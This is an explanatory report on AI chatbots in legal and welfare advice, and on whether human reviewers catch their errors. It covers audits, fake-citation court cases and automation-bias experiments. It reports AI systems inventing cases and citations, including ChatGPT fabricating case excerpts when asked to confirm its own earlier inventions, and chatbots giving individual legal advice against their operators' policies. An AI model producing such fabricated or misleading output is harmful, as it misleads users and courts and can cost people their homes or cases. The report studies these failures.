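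LITRG doesn't report how many questions it asked or what share of the answers were wrong. Its tests were also smaller than the government's and concentrated on tax. Both findings could be right, because a service can be 90% accurate overall and considerably worse on tax.

### Why average accuracy hides the costliest errors

Suppose 1,000 people put questions to each of two chatbots. In 900 cases, a wrong answer wastes £10 worth of somebody's time. In the other 100, it costs £5,000, perhaps through an unexpected tax bill. Both chatbots are 90% accurate:

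| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 900 simple questions | 855 | 810 |
| Correct answers to the 100 costly questions | 45 | 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Total cost of the errors | £275,450 | £50,900 |

Chatbot A's errors cost more than five times as much. Perfecting its simple answers would raise its overall accuracy to 94.5% but save only £450 of the £275,450.

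The question about a gift to a sister is a realistic example of one with a lot of money at stake. If the gift is a rental property that has gained £100,000 in value, the tax could be around £20,000. Far fewer people ask about this than about renewing a passport, so a wrong answer barely affects the average. The Government Digital Service could have its experts grade how much harm each wrong answer might do, and publish the results for each subject.

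Links to official guidance help users check answers, and GOV.UK Chat is better at providing them than MyCity was. But checking is hardest when the answer leaves something out. For example, someone who reads that a gift creates no tax has no obvious reason to look up how the law values gifts.

### An audit of 23 chatbots

The operators of MyCity and GOV.UK Chat chose each chatbot's sources and limits. Many people instead take their legal problems to general-purpose chatbots. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 American court cases into conversations to test how much of a lawyer's work these chatbots will do.

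In each case, a court had considered whether someone without a law licence had practised law. The cases involved immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law, all fields where bad advice can do lasting damage. For each case, the researchers wrote a first-person account of the client's problem and three requests for the kind of help the court had considered. In one, a couple in Ohio had fallen behind on their mortgage and faced foreclosure. The test user asked which documents to file, then asked for help writing them, and then asked for legal authorities to cite.

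The researchers ran every conversation three times with the user's state included and three times without it, on 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, which gave 26,910 responses. Under the rules for the Ohio case, a response that explained the usual options in a foreclosure was acceptable, but one that recommended a particular document or supplied a template counted as legal advice, even if it included a disclaimer.

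| Measure | All responses | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave legal advice | 58.4% | 20.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 88.5% (DeepSeek R1) |
| Suggested a lawyer or legal aid | 81.0% | 38.8% (OpenAI's chat-latest) | 96.0% (Gemma 2 2B) |

Only 61.5% of responses firmly referred the user to a lawyer, as in "you should contact an attorney". For 22 of the 23 models, referrals also became less common after the first request. But someone who has just received a draft court document probably needs a lawyer more than someone who has only asked a first question.

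Even in immigration, the field with the lowest rate, 52% of responses contained legal advice. The researchers designed the requests to elicit advice, and real users ask many easier questions, so these rates don't show how often chatbots give legal advice across all conversations about law. Another language model classified the responses, and its classifications matched those of two researchers less closely than the two researchers' classifications matched each other.

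Newer models gave more legal advice. If release date made no difference, a trend at least this strong would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time. The evidence for a fall in referrals was much weaker, since a fall at least as large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The mix of models may explain part of both trends, because the early models were all free to download and several were small, while all six commercial chatbots dated from October 2025 or later.

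Company policy may matter too. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. But Haiku was the default for free users and Fable was the top paid model, so the models differed in more than policy.

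### What four attorneys found wrong

A perfect court document counts as legal advice, so the share of responses that give legal advice doesn't measure how often they are wrong. MyCity's answer on vouchers was wrong, but it was a general statement about the law, which anyone may make, so it probably wasn't unauthorised practice.

Escher and colleagues asked four attorneys to read ten conversations each and judge their quality. The attorneys objected most to what the chatbots failed to ask. One injury attorney noted that the chatbots didn't ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological symptoms. Clients tend to mention broken bones and overlook other symptoms, and a settlement based only on the fractures could be far too low.

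When users facing foreclosure asked how to stop the sale of their home, chatbots recommended steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney would first have asked about their finances, since some owners would do better to delay the sale just long enough to sell the house themselves. The same weakness appeared in the FETCH tests and the hypothetical divorce in Cairo, where the opening message also left out the decisive fact.

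Some chatbots asked for facts they could not safely keep private. One asked an immigration client about overstayed visas and arrests, and several others asked whether the user or a relative had ever been deported. A lawyer has to keep such answers confidential, and the law generally protects them from disclosure in court, but a chatbot company does not have the same duties.

The attorneys also praised the chatbots for encouraging people to seek help and listing where to find it. The review involved only four attorneys and 40 conversations, so it identifies kinds of mistakes but can't show how common they are. The attorneys could see the researchers' labels while they read, which may have influenced them.

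### What people ask a legal chatbot

Real users often give even less information than the test users did. In 2023 Frank Bold, a Czech group that runs a law firm and a free advice centre, let the public put legal questions to GPT-4. Kuk and Harasta analysed 3,847 of these questions, from 1,252 people, in *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025). About 65% asked for information about the law and 35% for advice on what to do. Only 30% included any facts about the person's situation.

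At least 196 of the requests for advice therefore contained no facts, and the true number may be much higher. A human adviser would have started by asking for the facts, but Frank Bold's tool gave one answer to each question and allowed no follow-up. Other people pasted in long accounts full of personal details that a lawyer would not have needed.

These figures are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the questions and nobody checked the results. People may also write differently to chatbots now that they are used to talking with them. Still, software that treats every request for advice as complete would give many people confident answers to incomplete questions.

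### How people check the answers

Frank Bold told users not to trust its answers without verification, ideally by an experienced attorney. MyCity and GOV.UK Chat also asked users to check their answers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence that people do this in 153 first-hand accounts on Reddit from people who had used AI for their own legal problems.

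About 17% of the accounts described an independent check, such as asking a professional, looking up an official source or trying another model. In about 20%, the person showed the AI's advice to other Reddit users before deciding what to do. Most accounts mentioned neither. Some of these people may have checked without mentioning it, and people who post about their cases on Reddit are not typical. The researchers therefore treat their figure for unchecked advice as an upper limit.

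Fifteen of the 153 people compared several models. Comparing answers can catch some invented cases and careless mistakes, as FETCH's vote among cheap models improved its labels. It works less well when the models share an error. If several learned the old two-month threshold for rent arrears, their agreement would make the tenant more confident in the wrong rule.

People who can easily recognise bad legal advice have less need for a chatbot. Owens and colleagues argue that those who use one judge its answers by whether they sound like a lawyer's and are reassuring. Disclaimers do little about this, because people learn from them that an answer might be wrong but not which part to doubt.

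### Clients who believe the chatbot over the adviser

In its consultation response *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, Citizens Advice reports that its advisers have had difficulty with clients who don't believe them when a chatbot has said something different. It has also seen clients suffer after acting on a chatbot's bad advice. The charity doesn't say how often either happens, and advisers probably find it easier to remember clients who argued with them than clients who accepted what they said.

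A wrong answer from a public chatbot reaches the client before an adviser can correct it, whereas supervisors using Caddy can stop a wrong draft before the client hears it. If a chatbot has told the tenant that the judge must evict her and an adviser then explains that ground 8 fails, she has two answers, both stated confidently, and the chatbot's may be longer and come with citations. The adviser will probably have to show her the date on her notice and the official rule for that date, which takes time the service is already short of.

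She also has a decent reason to be sceptical, since advisers make mistakes too. If an adviser points to the source, she can use it to decide between the two answers instead of simply trusting one.

### Who may give legal advice

In the United States, each state decides who may practise law. In general, anyone may explain the law, but only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation or draft their court papers. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine, a court order to stop or jail. England is more permissive. It reserves certain work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, but anyone may give legal advice outside special fields such as immigration.

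The American rules exist to protect clients from incompetence and divided loyalties, but they also protect lawyers from competition. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found that lawyers made more complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers did, and that most enforcement officials saw few serious injuries to consumers in a given year.

In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for making wills and other documents, amounted to the practice of law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer, so a disclaimer can affect whether a product is legal there even if it doesn't affect whether customers rely on it.

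A pending case could help settle whether a chatbot can practise law. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person" who can practise law. If the court agrees, OpenAI could still face other claims, such as one for misleading consumers.

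### Who is liable without a professional

A client who gets bad advice from a lawyer can sue for malpractice and complain to the body that licensed the lawyer. At Garfield, a solicitor has a duty to supervise the software's work, and the firm carries insurance. When no professional is involved, the person who acted on the answer usually bears the loss. In the United States, a non-lawyer generally can't be liable for legal malpractice, because there is no lawyer–client relationship. The taxpayer who gave her sister a house would still owe the tax, whatever GOV.UK Chat had told her.

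Operators can be held liable for their chatbots' errors. Shortly before the investigation into MyCity, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Kevin Kim, New York's commissioner for small businesses, said of the dispute at a March 2024 panel, "That can't happen to government." But the passenger had relied on the airline's description of its own fares. It would be harder to hold a company responsible for a general chatbot's account of the law, particularly if the user had accepted terms that warned against relying on it.

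The FTC's order against DoNotPay shows the limits of consumer law as a substitute for a lawyer's review. The order could return some money and stop an exaggerated claim, but it couldn't reopen a case that a customer had lost because of a bad document.

### Whether strict rules leave people with no help

The main argument for letting chatbots give legal advice is that most people who need a lawyer won't get one. Owens and colleagues cite the Legal Services Corporation's finding that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Telling someone in that position to consult a lawyer is of little use. Some scholars would exempt chatbots that pass a certification test, and others would stop applying the rules to software.

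Escher and colleagues reply that nobody has shown chatbots to be better than nothing. They cite research in which people who drafted court documents with AI had worse results. That comparison may make the software look worse than it is, because people with weak cases or no other help may be the most likely to use it. But bad advice can leave someone worse off than no advice. For example, an immigrant who files the wrong application may alert officials who would not otherwise have known about her.

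Under a ban on legal advice, a chatbot could still explain how a foreclosure works, list the deadlines and give the phone number of the nearest legal aid office. Even under the American rules, it could tell everyone facing eviction to attend the hearing, which is what tenants most need to know.

She would lose the answer about her own case, and general information is not enough for everyone. Someone who has to file a written defence by Friday and can't find a lawyer needs help writing it. The best compromise for such people is probably to let AI tools give advice on narrow, standard problems, provided that lawyers have tested the tools on that task and the operators must compensate people for serious mistakes. Escher and colleagues suggest that clearing a criminal record could be suitable, because the client's goal is obvious and the procedure is simple. Immigration would be a poor first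 choice, since the client may not know which facts are dangerous to disclose and a mistake can lead to deportation.

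## Lawyers who signed drafts they had not checked

No qualified person is responsible for a public chatbot's replies, but a lawyer who signs court papers is responsible for their contents and can lose their career over a false statement. Lawyers have nevertheless filed arguments that rely on nonexistent cases. One of the best-documented English examples began at a law centre, a charity that gives free legal help.

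### Ayinde v Haringey

Frederick Ayinde was homeless and had serious kidney disease when he challenged the London Borough of Haringey's refusal to house him. He had slept on park benches, and in July 2024 he had a heart attack. Haringey Law Centre applied for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes what happened next.

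Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister (a trainee in the last stage of qualifying), drafted and signed the grounds of the claim in August 2024. She cited five cases that do not exist. The reference number she gave for one of them, *El Gendi*, belongs to a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 obliges a council to house someone while it reviews its decision, but the section provides that a council "may" do so.

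Nobody raised the problem for more than five months. In October 2024 a deputy judge allowed the claim to proceed and ordered the council to house Ayinde. The council ignored the court's deadlines and never filed a defence. Then a council lawyer, apparently new to the job, tried to look up the cases, and on 4 February 2025 the council told the law centre that it could not find five of them.

The law centre's paralegal asked Forey for copies of the cases that day, and so did her supervisor, Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the centre. The paralegal kept asking for weeks. Forey sent no cases, but on 4 March she sent them a draft reply to the council and asked whether one of them could review it. Amadigwe told the paralegal to change "I" and "me" to "we" and send it. The reply dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them.

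Mr Justice Ritchie ruled on the council's complaint in the High Court in April 2025 (*Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, 2025). He found that Forey had included the fake cases without caring whether they existed, and ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He also cut the amount the council owed for her drafting from £1,500 to £500. Forey had cited one of the fake cases to support an argument about Ayinde's health that the judge thought was good without it.

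Nobody has proved that the cases came from AI. Forey denied using it for research, and later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. She had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so she could not show the court where the cases came from.

### Al-Haroun and the judgment on both cases

In the joined case, no one disputed that AI had been used. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million and did some of the legal research himself, partly with public AI tools. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on this research without checking it, even in his own witness statement. A judicial assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. One of the fake decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice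 Dias, the judge reading the papers.

Two judges considered the cases together in June 2025 and reached different conclusions about each person:

| Person | Part in the case | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Forey, pupil barrister | Drafted and signed Ayinde's grounds, and drafted the reply to the council | There was enough evidence to start contempt proceedings, but the court chose not to and referred her to her regulator |
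| Victor Amadigwe, solicitor | Instructed Forey and approved the reply | His response to the council's warning was inadequate, and the court referred him to his regulator, the SRA |
| The law centre's paralegal | Asked for the cases and sent the reply on instructions | Not at fault in any way |
| Hamad Al-Haroun, client | Did the research | He did not mean to mislead anyone, and his mistakes did not excuse his lawyers |
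| Abid Hussain, solicitor | Put the research before the court | A "lamentable failure" to make basic checks, but no contempt, and a referral to the SRA |
| Al-Haroun's barrister | Saw the papers and advised against the application | No referral, since he had not put the material before the court |

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work.

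Regulators had warned about invented cases since 2023, and the court concluded that publishing guidance was not enough. It told managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) to take practical measures, and warned that it would ask in future hearings whether they had done so. It also asked the barristers' regulator to examine how Forey's chambers had trained and supervised her. Forey said nobody had checked her written work, which her chambers disputed. The Upper Tribunal (2026), which hears immigration cases, has since used the judgment as a guide when lawyers are suspected of using AI.

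### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case of this kind was an American passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* explains that his lawyer was not admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague at the same firm became the attorney of record while the original lawyer kept writing the briefs. The original lawyer used ChatGPT, and neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find seven of the cases he cited.

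When the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the cases, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that he might not have punished them if they had admitted the problem early (Ambrogi, 2023, *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases*). He imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which the firm was jointly liable (Southern District of New York, 2023, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*). The English judgment, however, describes the penalty as $5,000 each for the two lawyers and the firm.

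### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. With a few exceptions, he includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, not if an opponent merely alleged it. On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

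*Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that the database had about 90 entries in spring 2025 and 1,333 in April 2026. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) gives 712 for late December 2025. By these figures, the database grew by about 5.4 cases a day between December and April and about five a day from then until October. So the daily number of new cases is high but no longer seems to be rising.

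In a May 2026 copy of the database, 28 of the 50 newest entries concern people representing themselves, and 18 concern lawyers in private practice or similar roles. The other four concern judges, a prosecutor and an arbitrator. Nine of the 18 entries about lawyers list a financial penalty, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500.

These are only the errors that courts noticed and wrote about. The other side in a lawsuit has a reason to look up every case, but in Ayinde the false citations stood for months because the council barely took part. No opponent reads a charity's advice letter, so a similar mistake there could easily go unnoticed.

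### A citation review that failed

Large firms with written procedures have made the same mistake. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion containing hallucinated citations, which the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found. Earlier in the year, lawyers from Boies Schiller had also apologised for hallucinated content in a lawsuit against Amazon, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.

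Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers must complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracks whether they do. The firm trains them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads its restructuring group, admitted that the lawyers on the motion had not followed the AI policy. The firm's separate citation review missed both the AI's errors and others that people had apparently made, as Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports.

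Dietderich's explanation leaves open whether the reviewer skipped the citations or looked at them and missed the errors. These problems need different remedies, since more training on hallucinations would not help a reviewer who had no time to open the cases. A firm can find out which happened if it requires the reviewer to record where they found each cited case and which paragraph supports the argument. The partner who signs the motion could then look for gaps in the record and open a few of the cases to test it. If this record took an extra minute per citation, a motion with 40 citations would take 40 minutes longer to review.

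### When nobody looks up the case

The solicitors in Ayinde and Al-Haroun each relied on somebody else. The law centre did not check its barristers' citations because it had not occurred to Amadigwe that a barrister would cite nonexistent cases. Hussain relied on his client, who relied on the software. Hussain's lawyer also pointed out that a barrister had seen the papers and raised no concerns.

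A simple search would have caught the fake citations. Somebody other than the drafter should enter every citation in a free official database, open the judgment and compare the names of the parties. The names matter because a reviewer who checked only that *El Gendi*'s reference number existed would have approved the citation.

If checking a citation takes two minutes, which is a guess, Forey's five fake cases would have taken ten minutes to check and Al-Haroun's 45 citations an hour and a half. But a law centre would have to check every document it files, which would take about 67 hours a year if it filed 200 documents with ten citations each.

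The risk to clients is a better reason to do that much work than a £2,000 penalty every few years, which would not justify it alone. A court can refuse to consider a document with false citations. In May 2026, for example, a federal court in Maine struck out a lawyer's brief that contained a fabricated case. A client facing eviction may not get another chance to make the argument.

Ordinary software can do much of the checking by searching for each reference number and comparing the names, leaving a person to investigate the mismatches. Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker, so he has an interest in showing that the problem is common, although anyone can read the decisions he lists.

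### When one AI tool checks another

The original lawyer in Mata went back to the cases after the other side questioned them, but he asked ChatGPT for their text, which it could invent as well as the cases.

Research tools made for lawyers use retrieval but still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites rates of 17% to 33% from a 2025 article. Newer versions may do better, but three of the 18 entries about lawyers in the May 2026 sample name legal products from LexisNexis or CoCounsel.

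A British tax tribunal had suggested asking an AI tool not to answer when it is unsure, but the High Court doubted that this reduces the risk much. The reliable alternative is for a person to open the judgment in an official database, which takes no more than two minutes.

A second AI tool can still help by warning a lawyer that a draft contains fake cases. Suppose it catches each fake 80% of the time and its misses are independent of one another. If a document has five fakes, the tool would catch at least one more than 99.9% of the time, so a lawyer who responds to any flagged fake by checking every citation would almost always find the problem. But the tool would miss at least one fake about 67% of the time, and a lawyer who deletes only the flagged cases would leave the missed ones in the document. The odds are worse if both tools tend to make the same mistakes.

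Lawyers have made this error even after a judge warned them. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case described in the English judgment, lawyers removed two citations that a judge had questioned, then filed a revised brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

### When the citation is right and the law is wrong

Amadigwe has since told his colleagues to check every citation that a barrister gives them. That would have caught the five fake cases, but checking only that each citation existed would have missed the misreading of section 188(3), which is real. Similarly, 27 of the 45 citations in Al-Haroun were to real cases. One American state's amended court rules now require people to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", but a lawyer could do that and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

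To catch these mistakes, someone who knows the subject has to read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it. For section 188(3), this would have taken a housing lawyer a few minutes, since the answer depends on the word "may". Cases take longer, and reading the relevant parts of the 27 real cases cited in Al-Haroun would have taken nearly seven hours at 15 minutes each.

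Few charities could do this for every authority, so a reviewer should start with the ones the result depends on. In Ayinde, that means the statute behind the first ground. In the example of the tenant with rent arrears, it means the rule on ground 8 and the date of her notice. To guard against automation bias, the reviewer should read each rule before reading the draft's explanation of it.

### Whether the signer deserves the blame

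The courts have mostly punished the people who signed or filed the documents. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to be wary of this. Madeleine Clare Elish, who researched accidents in complex automated systems, argues that people often blame an operator who had only limited control over what happened. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France plane. Naughton, a newspaper columnist, also applies the idea to the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

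In Elish's account, designers, managers and software all help to determine how such a system behaves. The organisation keeps a person nearby to take over when the software fails, often at short notice and with poor information. If that person also fails, their mistake is the easiest to see, so investigators and reporters concentrate on it and overlook the design. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry, explains in its summary of her work that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation while the operator takes the blame.

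This is a poor description of most of the lawyers here. A safety driver may have seconds to react, but Forey had a month between the council's first letter and the law centre's reply. She could have searched the National Archives' website for free, and Hussain could have done the same before he signed his witness statement. No software set their deadlines or filed the papers for them, and each could have removed any citation they couldn't find.

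The court thought Forey had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would have been contempt of court. But the court took seriously the concern that somebody had given a very junior lawyer work beyond her competence. It chose not to start proceedings, partly because in a case against her alone it could not examine the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. Those people may share the blame, but Forey should still have looked up each case before citing it.

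Elish's argument fits the paralegal much better. The reply about "cosmetic errors" went out in her name, and Ritchie attributed it to her when he called it "remarkable". But Forey had written it and Amadigwe had approved it. The paralegal had no authority to rewrite it, and she had spent a month asking for the missing cases. The court learned this only from internal emails and notes, which it could read because Ayinde gave up his right to keep his lawyers' communications private. Without them, she might have kept the blame for the letter.

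The companies that make the tools also escaped penalties, as we would expect from Elish's argument. The courts were using their powers over the lawyers who appear before them, so in Mata the lawyers and their firm were liable and OpenAI was not. This is fair to the extent that the lawyers promised the court accurate work and OpenAI didn't. But it gives the companies little financial reason to stop their products from inventing cases.

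Blaming the signer is less fair when their employer gives them too little time or information to check the draft. A Citizens Advice supervisor who gets two minutes for each Caddy draft, and isn't told the date of the tenant's notice, is unlikely to catch the wrong arrears threshold. The manager who set that pace should also answer for the mistake. The High Court's warning to managing partners and heads of chambers allows for this, because a judge can ask how much time and training the signer was given.

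## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong drafts

Reviewers who have enough time and every reason to be careful can still approve a wrong draft. The usual explanation is automation bias, which means trusting the machine too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a supervisor approves a draft that uses the old arrears threshold. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a Monday hearing that the draft doesn't mention.

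Carelessness doesn't fully explain why reviewers miss errors. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military traced the problem to how people divide their attention. A busy person gives less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling. Language models may make this worse because they explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

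### Benefits caseworkers and wrong suggestions

The most useful experiment for advice services involved 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave each caseworker 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

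Caseworkers scored 49% on their own and 70% on average with suggestions. To measure the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers compared answers to 35 questions that had appeared with one:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% correct | 73% | 18.5% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

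Caseworkers corrected fewer than one wrong suggestion in five. Some others may have rejected the suggestion and picked a different wrong option, but the client would still get a wrong answer. The results on the easy questions are the most worrying, because most caseworkers could answer these questions correctly unaided, yet many answered wrongly when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. There were only four easy questions, so the 30% figure is imprecise.

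If right and wrong suggestions always had the effects in the top row, a chatbot would need to be right only about 36% of the time for caseworkers to do as well on average with it as without it. A chatbot that was right half the time would raise the average, but clients whose questions it got wrong would be worse off than before, which a service that looked only at the average would miss.

The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. They ignored good advice too, scoring only 65% on hard questions when every suggestion was correct.

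The test was harsher than real work in some ways. The researchers chose difficult questions and asked caseworkers not to look anything up, and 37% of participants failed an attention check. A Citizens Advice supervisor can open the guidance and usually knows more than the adviser who asked, so the result is more relevant to advisers who approve drafts themselves.

Pathologists did much better than the caseworkers in a trial of software for diagnosing lung disease. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 readings with the software's help, and its prediction was wrong in 120. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, a pathologist who had been right without the software adopted its wrong answer. This figure leaves out cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. The pathologists were experts examining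 the evidence itself, while the caseworkers could check the chatbot only against their memory.

### Colorado's unemployment adjudicators

Stanford researchers ran a randomised trial with Colorado's unemployment benefit agency, whose adjudicators decide whether people who have left a job qualify. When the worker's account differs from the employer's, or leaves something out, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions. In the trial, software drafted these questions. One model suggested topics, the adjudicator chose among them or typed instructions, and a second model wrote the questions.

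In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight adjudicators work on real past claims, with an AI tool one week and without it the next, producing 788 drafts. Six senior or quality-control staff then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

Adjudicators sent the model's questions unedited 22% of the time and discarded them 1% of the time. The staff clearly preferred the edited versions to the originals. Magesh and colleagues concluded that there was little sign of automation bias.

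The trial shows that these adjudicators did more than click "approve", but it can't show what share of the errors they caught, because the researchers hadn't identified the errors in the drafts beforehand. An adjudicator who improved four questions but missed that the fifth rested on a misread date would still look like an active editor.

These participants may have had unusually good conditions for catching errors. They had no backlog and knew researchers were watching. Because they chose the topics, they also had to think about the claim before they saw any questions. The caseworkers in Los Angeles, by contrast, saw the suggestion and the question together.

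The tool saved only four seconds per draft on average and didn't improve overall quality compared with adjudicators working alone. All eight adjudicators still called it useful, and half thought it saved time. Drafts improved for two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed, but two people are too few to tell whether this would happen elsewhere. The model is also old now, and it was small because the state required claimants' data to stay on its own systems.

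### Physicians who reviewed an AI's interviews

Neither experiment tested a complete service in which software interviews the client and drafts the advice, and a qualified person approves it. The nearest test comes from medicine. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, most of them at Google, had actors play patients in 60 scenarios. An AI system interviewed each patient by text message, under instructions not to give individual medical advice. It then wrote a case note, with a diagnosis and a plan, and a draft message to the patient.

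An experienced physician received the note, the draft and the full transcript. The physician could edit anything, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Human clinicians also did the interviews and drafting under the same rules, and the reviewing physicians didn't know which drafts came from the AI.

The AI's first-choice diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for early-career physicians and 63% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It also asked about more of the warning signs on the examiners' list, though it missed over a third of them.

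The reviews were less impressive:

| What happened in the AI's 60 cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 56 |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 4 |
| Edits made no difference to its quality | 43 |
| Edits made it worse | 13 |

Independent physicians approved of the reviewer's decision in only half the cases. In the rest, they usually thought the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately. As with Caddy's approval rate, the share of drafts reviewers passed was a poor guide to how well they had reviewed them.

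Some of this may be disagreement between doctors rather than bad reviewing. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and the judges had different ideas of what the notes were for. The reviewers consistently corrected statements the AI had made up, so they seem to have been better at removing false statements than at improving a diagnosis that was already fairly good.

The transcript probably helped. In one case the AI overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could catch that by reading what the patient had said, but the transcript wouldn't help if the AI had never asked about the pain.

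Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. Physicians still found it tiring, partly because the AI's notes were long. The time saving is promising for advice services, but the patients were actors and the physicians bore no real responsibility for them. A reviewer who knows that a machine wrote the draft may also trust it more, or less, than these physicians did.

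### When two are better than one

In a 2024 meta-analysis of earlier experiments of this kind, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with a machine did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better at the task, and to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. A plausible reason is that people who are more skilled at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

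Later work mostly agrees. The Los Angeles caseworkers scored 76% with chatbots that were at least 96% accurate, so they would have done much better by copying every suggestion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but neither arrangement automatically beat the AI alone.

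The Colorado result doesn't fully fit the 2024 finding that pairing a person with a model helps when the person is the better of the two. The staff preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's, yet adjudicators working with the model did no better on average than adjudicators working alone. Being better than the model apparently isn't enough if the time saved on drafting goes into fixing the model's draft.

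These comparisons don't by themselves show that an advice service would do best to remove the reviewer, because they mostly count every error equally. A reviewer who makes ten good answers slightly worse but stops one draft that would have led to a tenant losing her home has done something very valuable, even though the average score falls.

### A thousand drafts

Suppose software writes 1,000 drafts and 200 are wrong. If reviewers check every draft and catch 75% of the wrong ones, 50 wrong answers go out.

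Now suppose the service checks only the 400 drafts that seem most doubtful, and these contain 160 of the errors. Reviewers catch 120 and miss 40. Another 40 wrong drafts go out unread, which makes 80 in all, for 60% less reviewing. In general:

wrong answers sent = 200 − share of errors caught × errors among the reviewed drafts

| Share of errors reviewers catch | All 1,000 reviewed | 400 most doubtful reviewed | 400 random drafts reviewed |
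|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 48 | 124 |
| 75% | 50 | 80 | 140 |
| 18.5%, as in Los Angeles | 163 | 170 | 185 |

In the middle row, the service avoids 600 reviews and sends 30 more wrong answers, so stopping one error would take 20 reviews, or 100 minutes of work at five minutes each. That would be well worth it for eviction advice but probably not for a question about opening hours.

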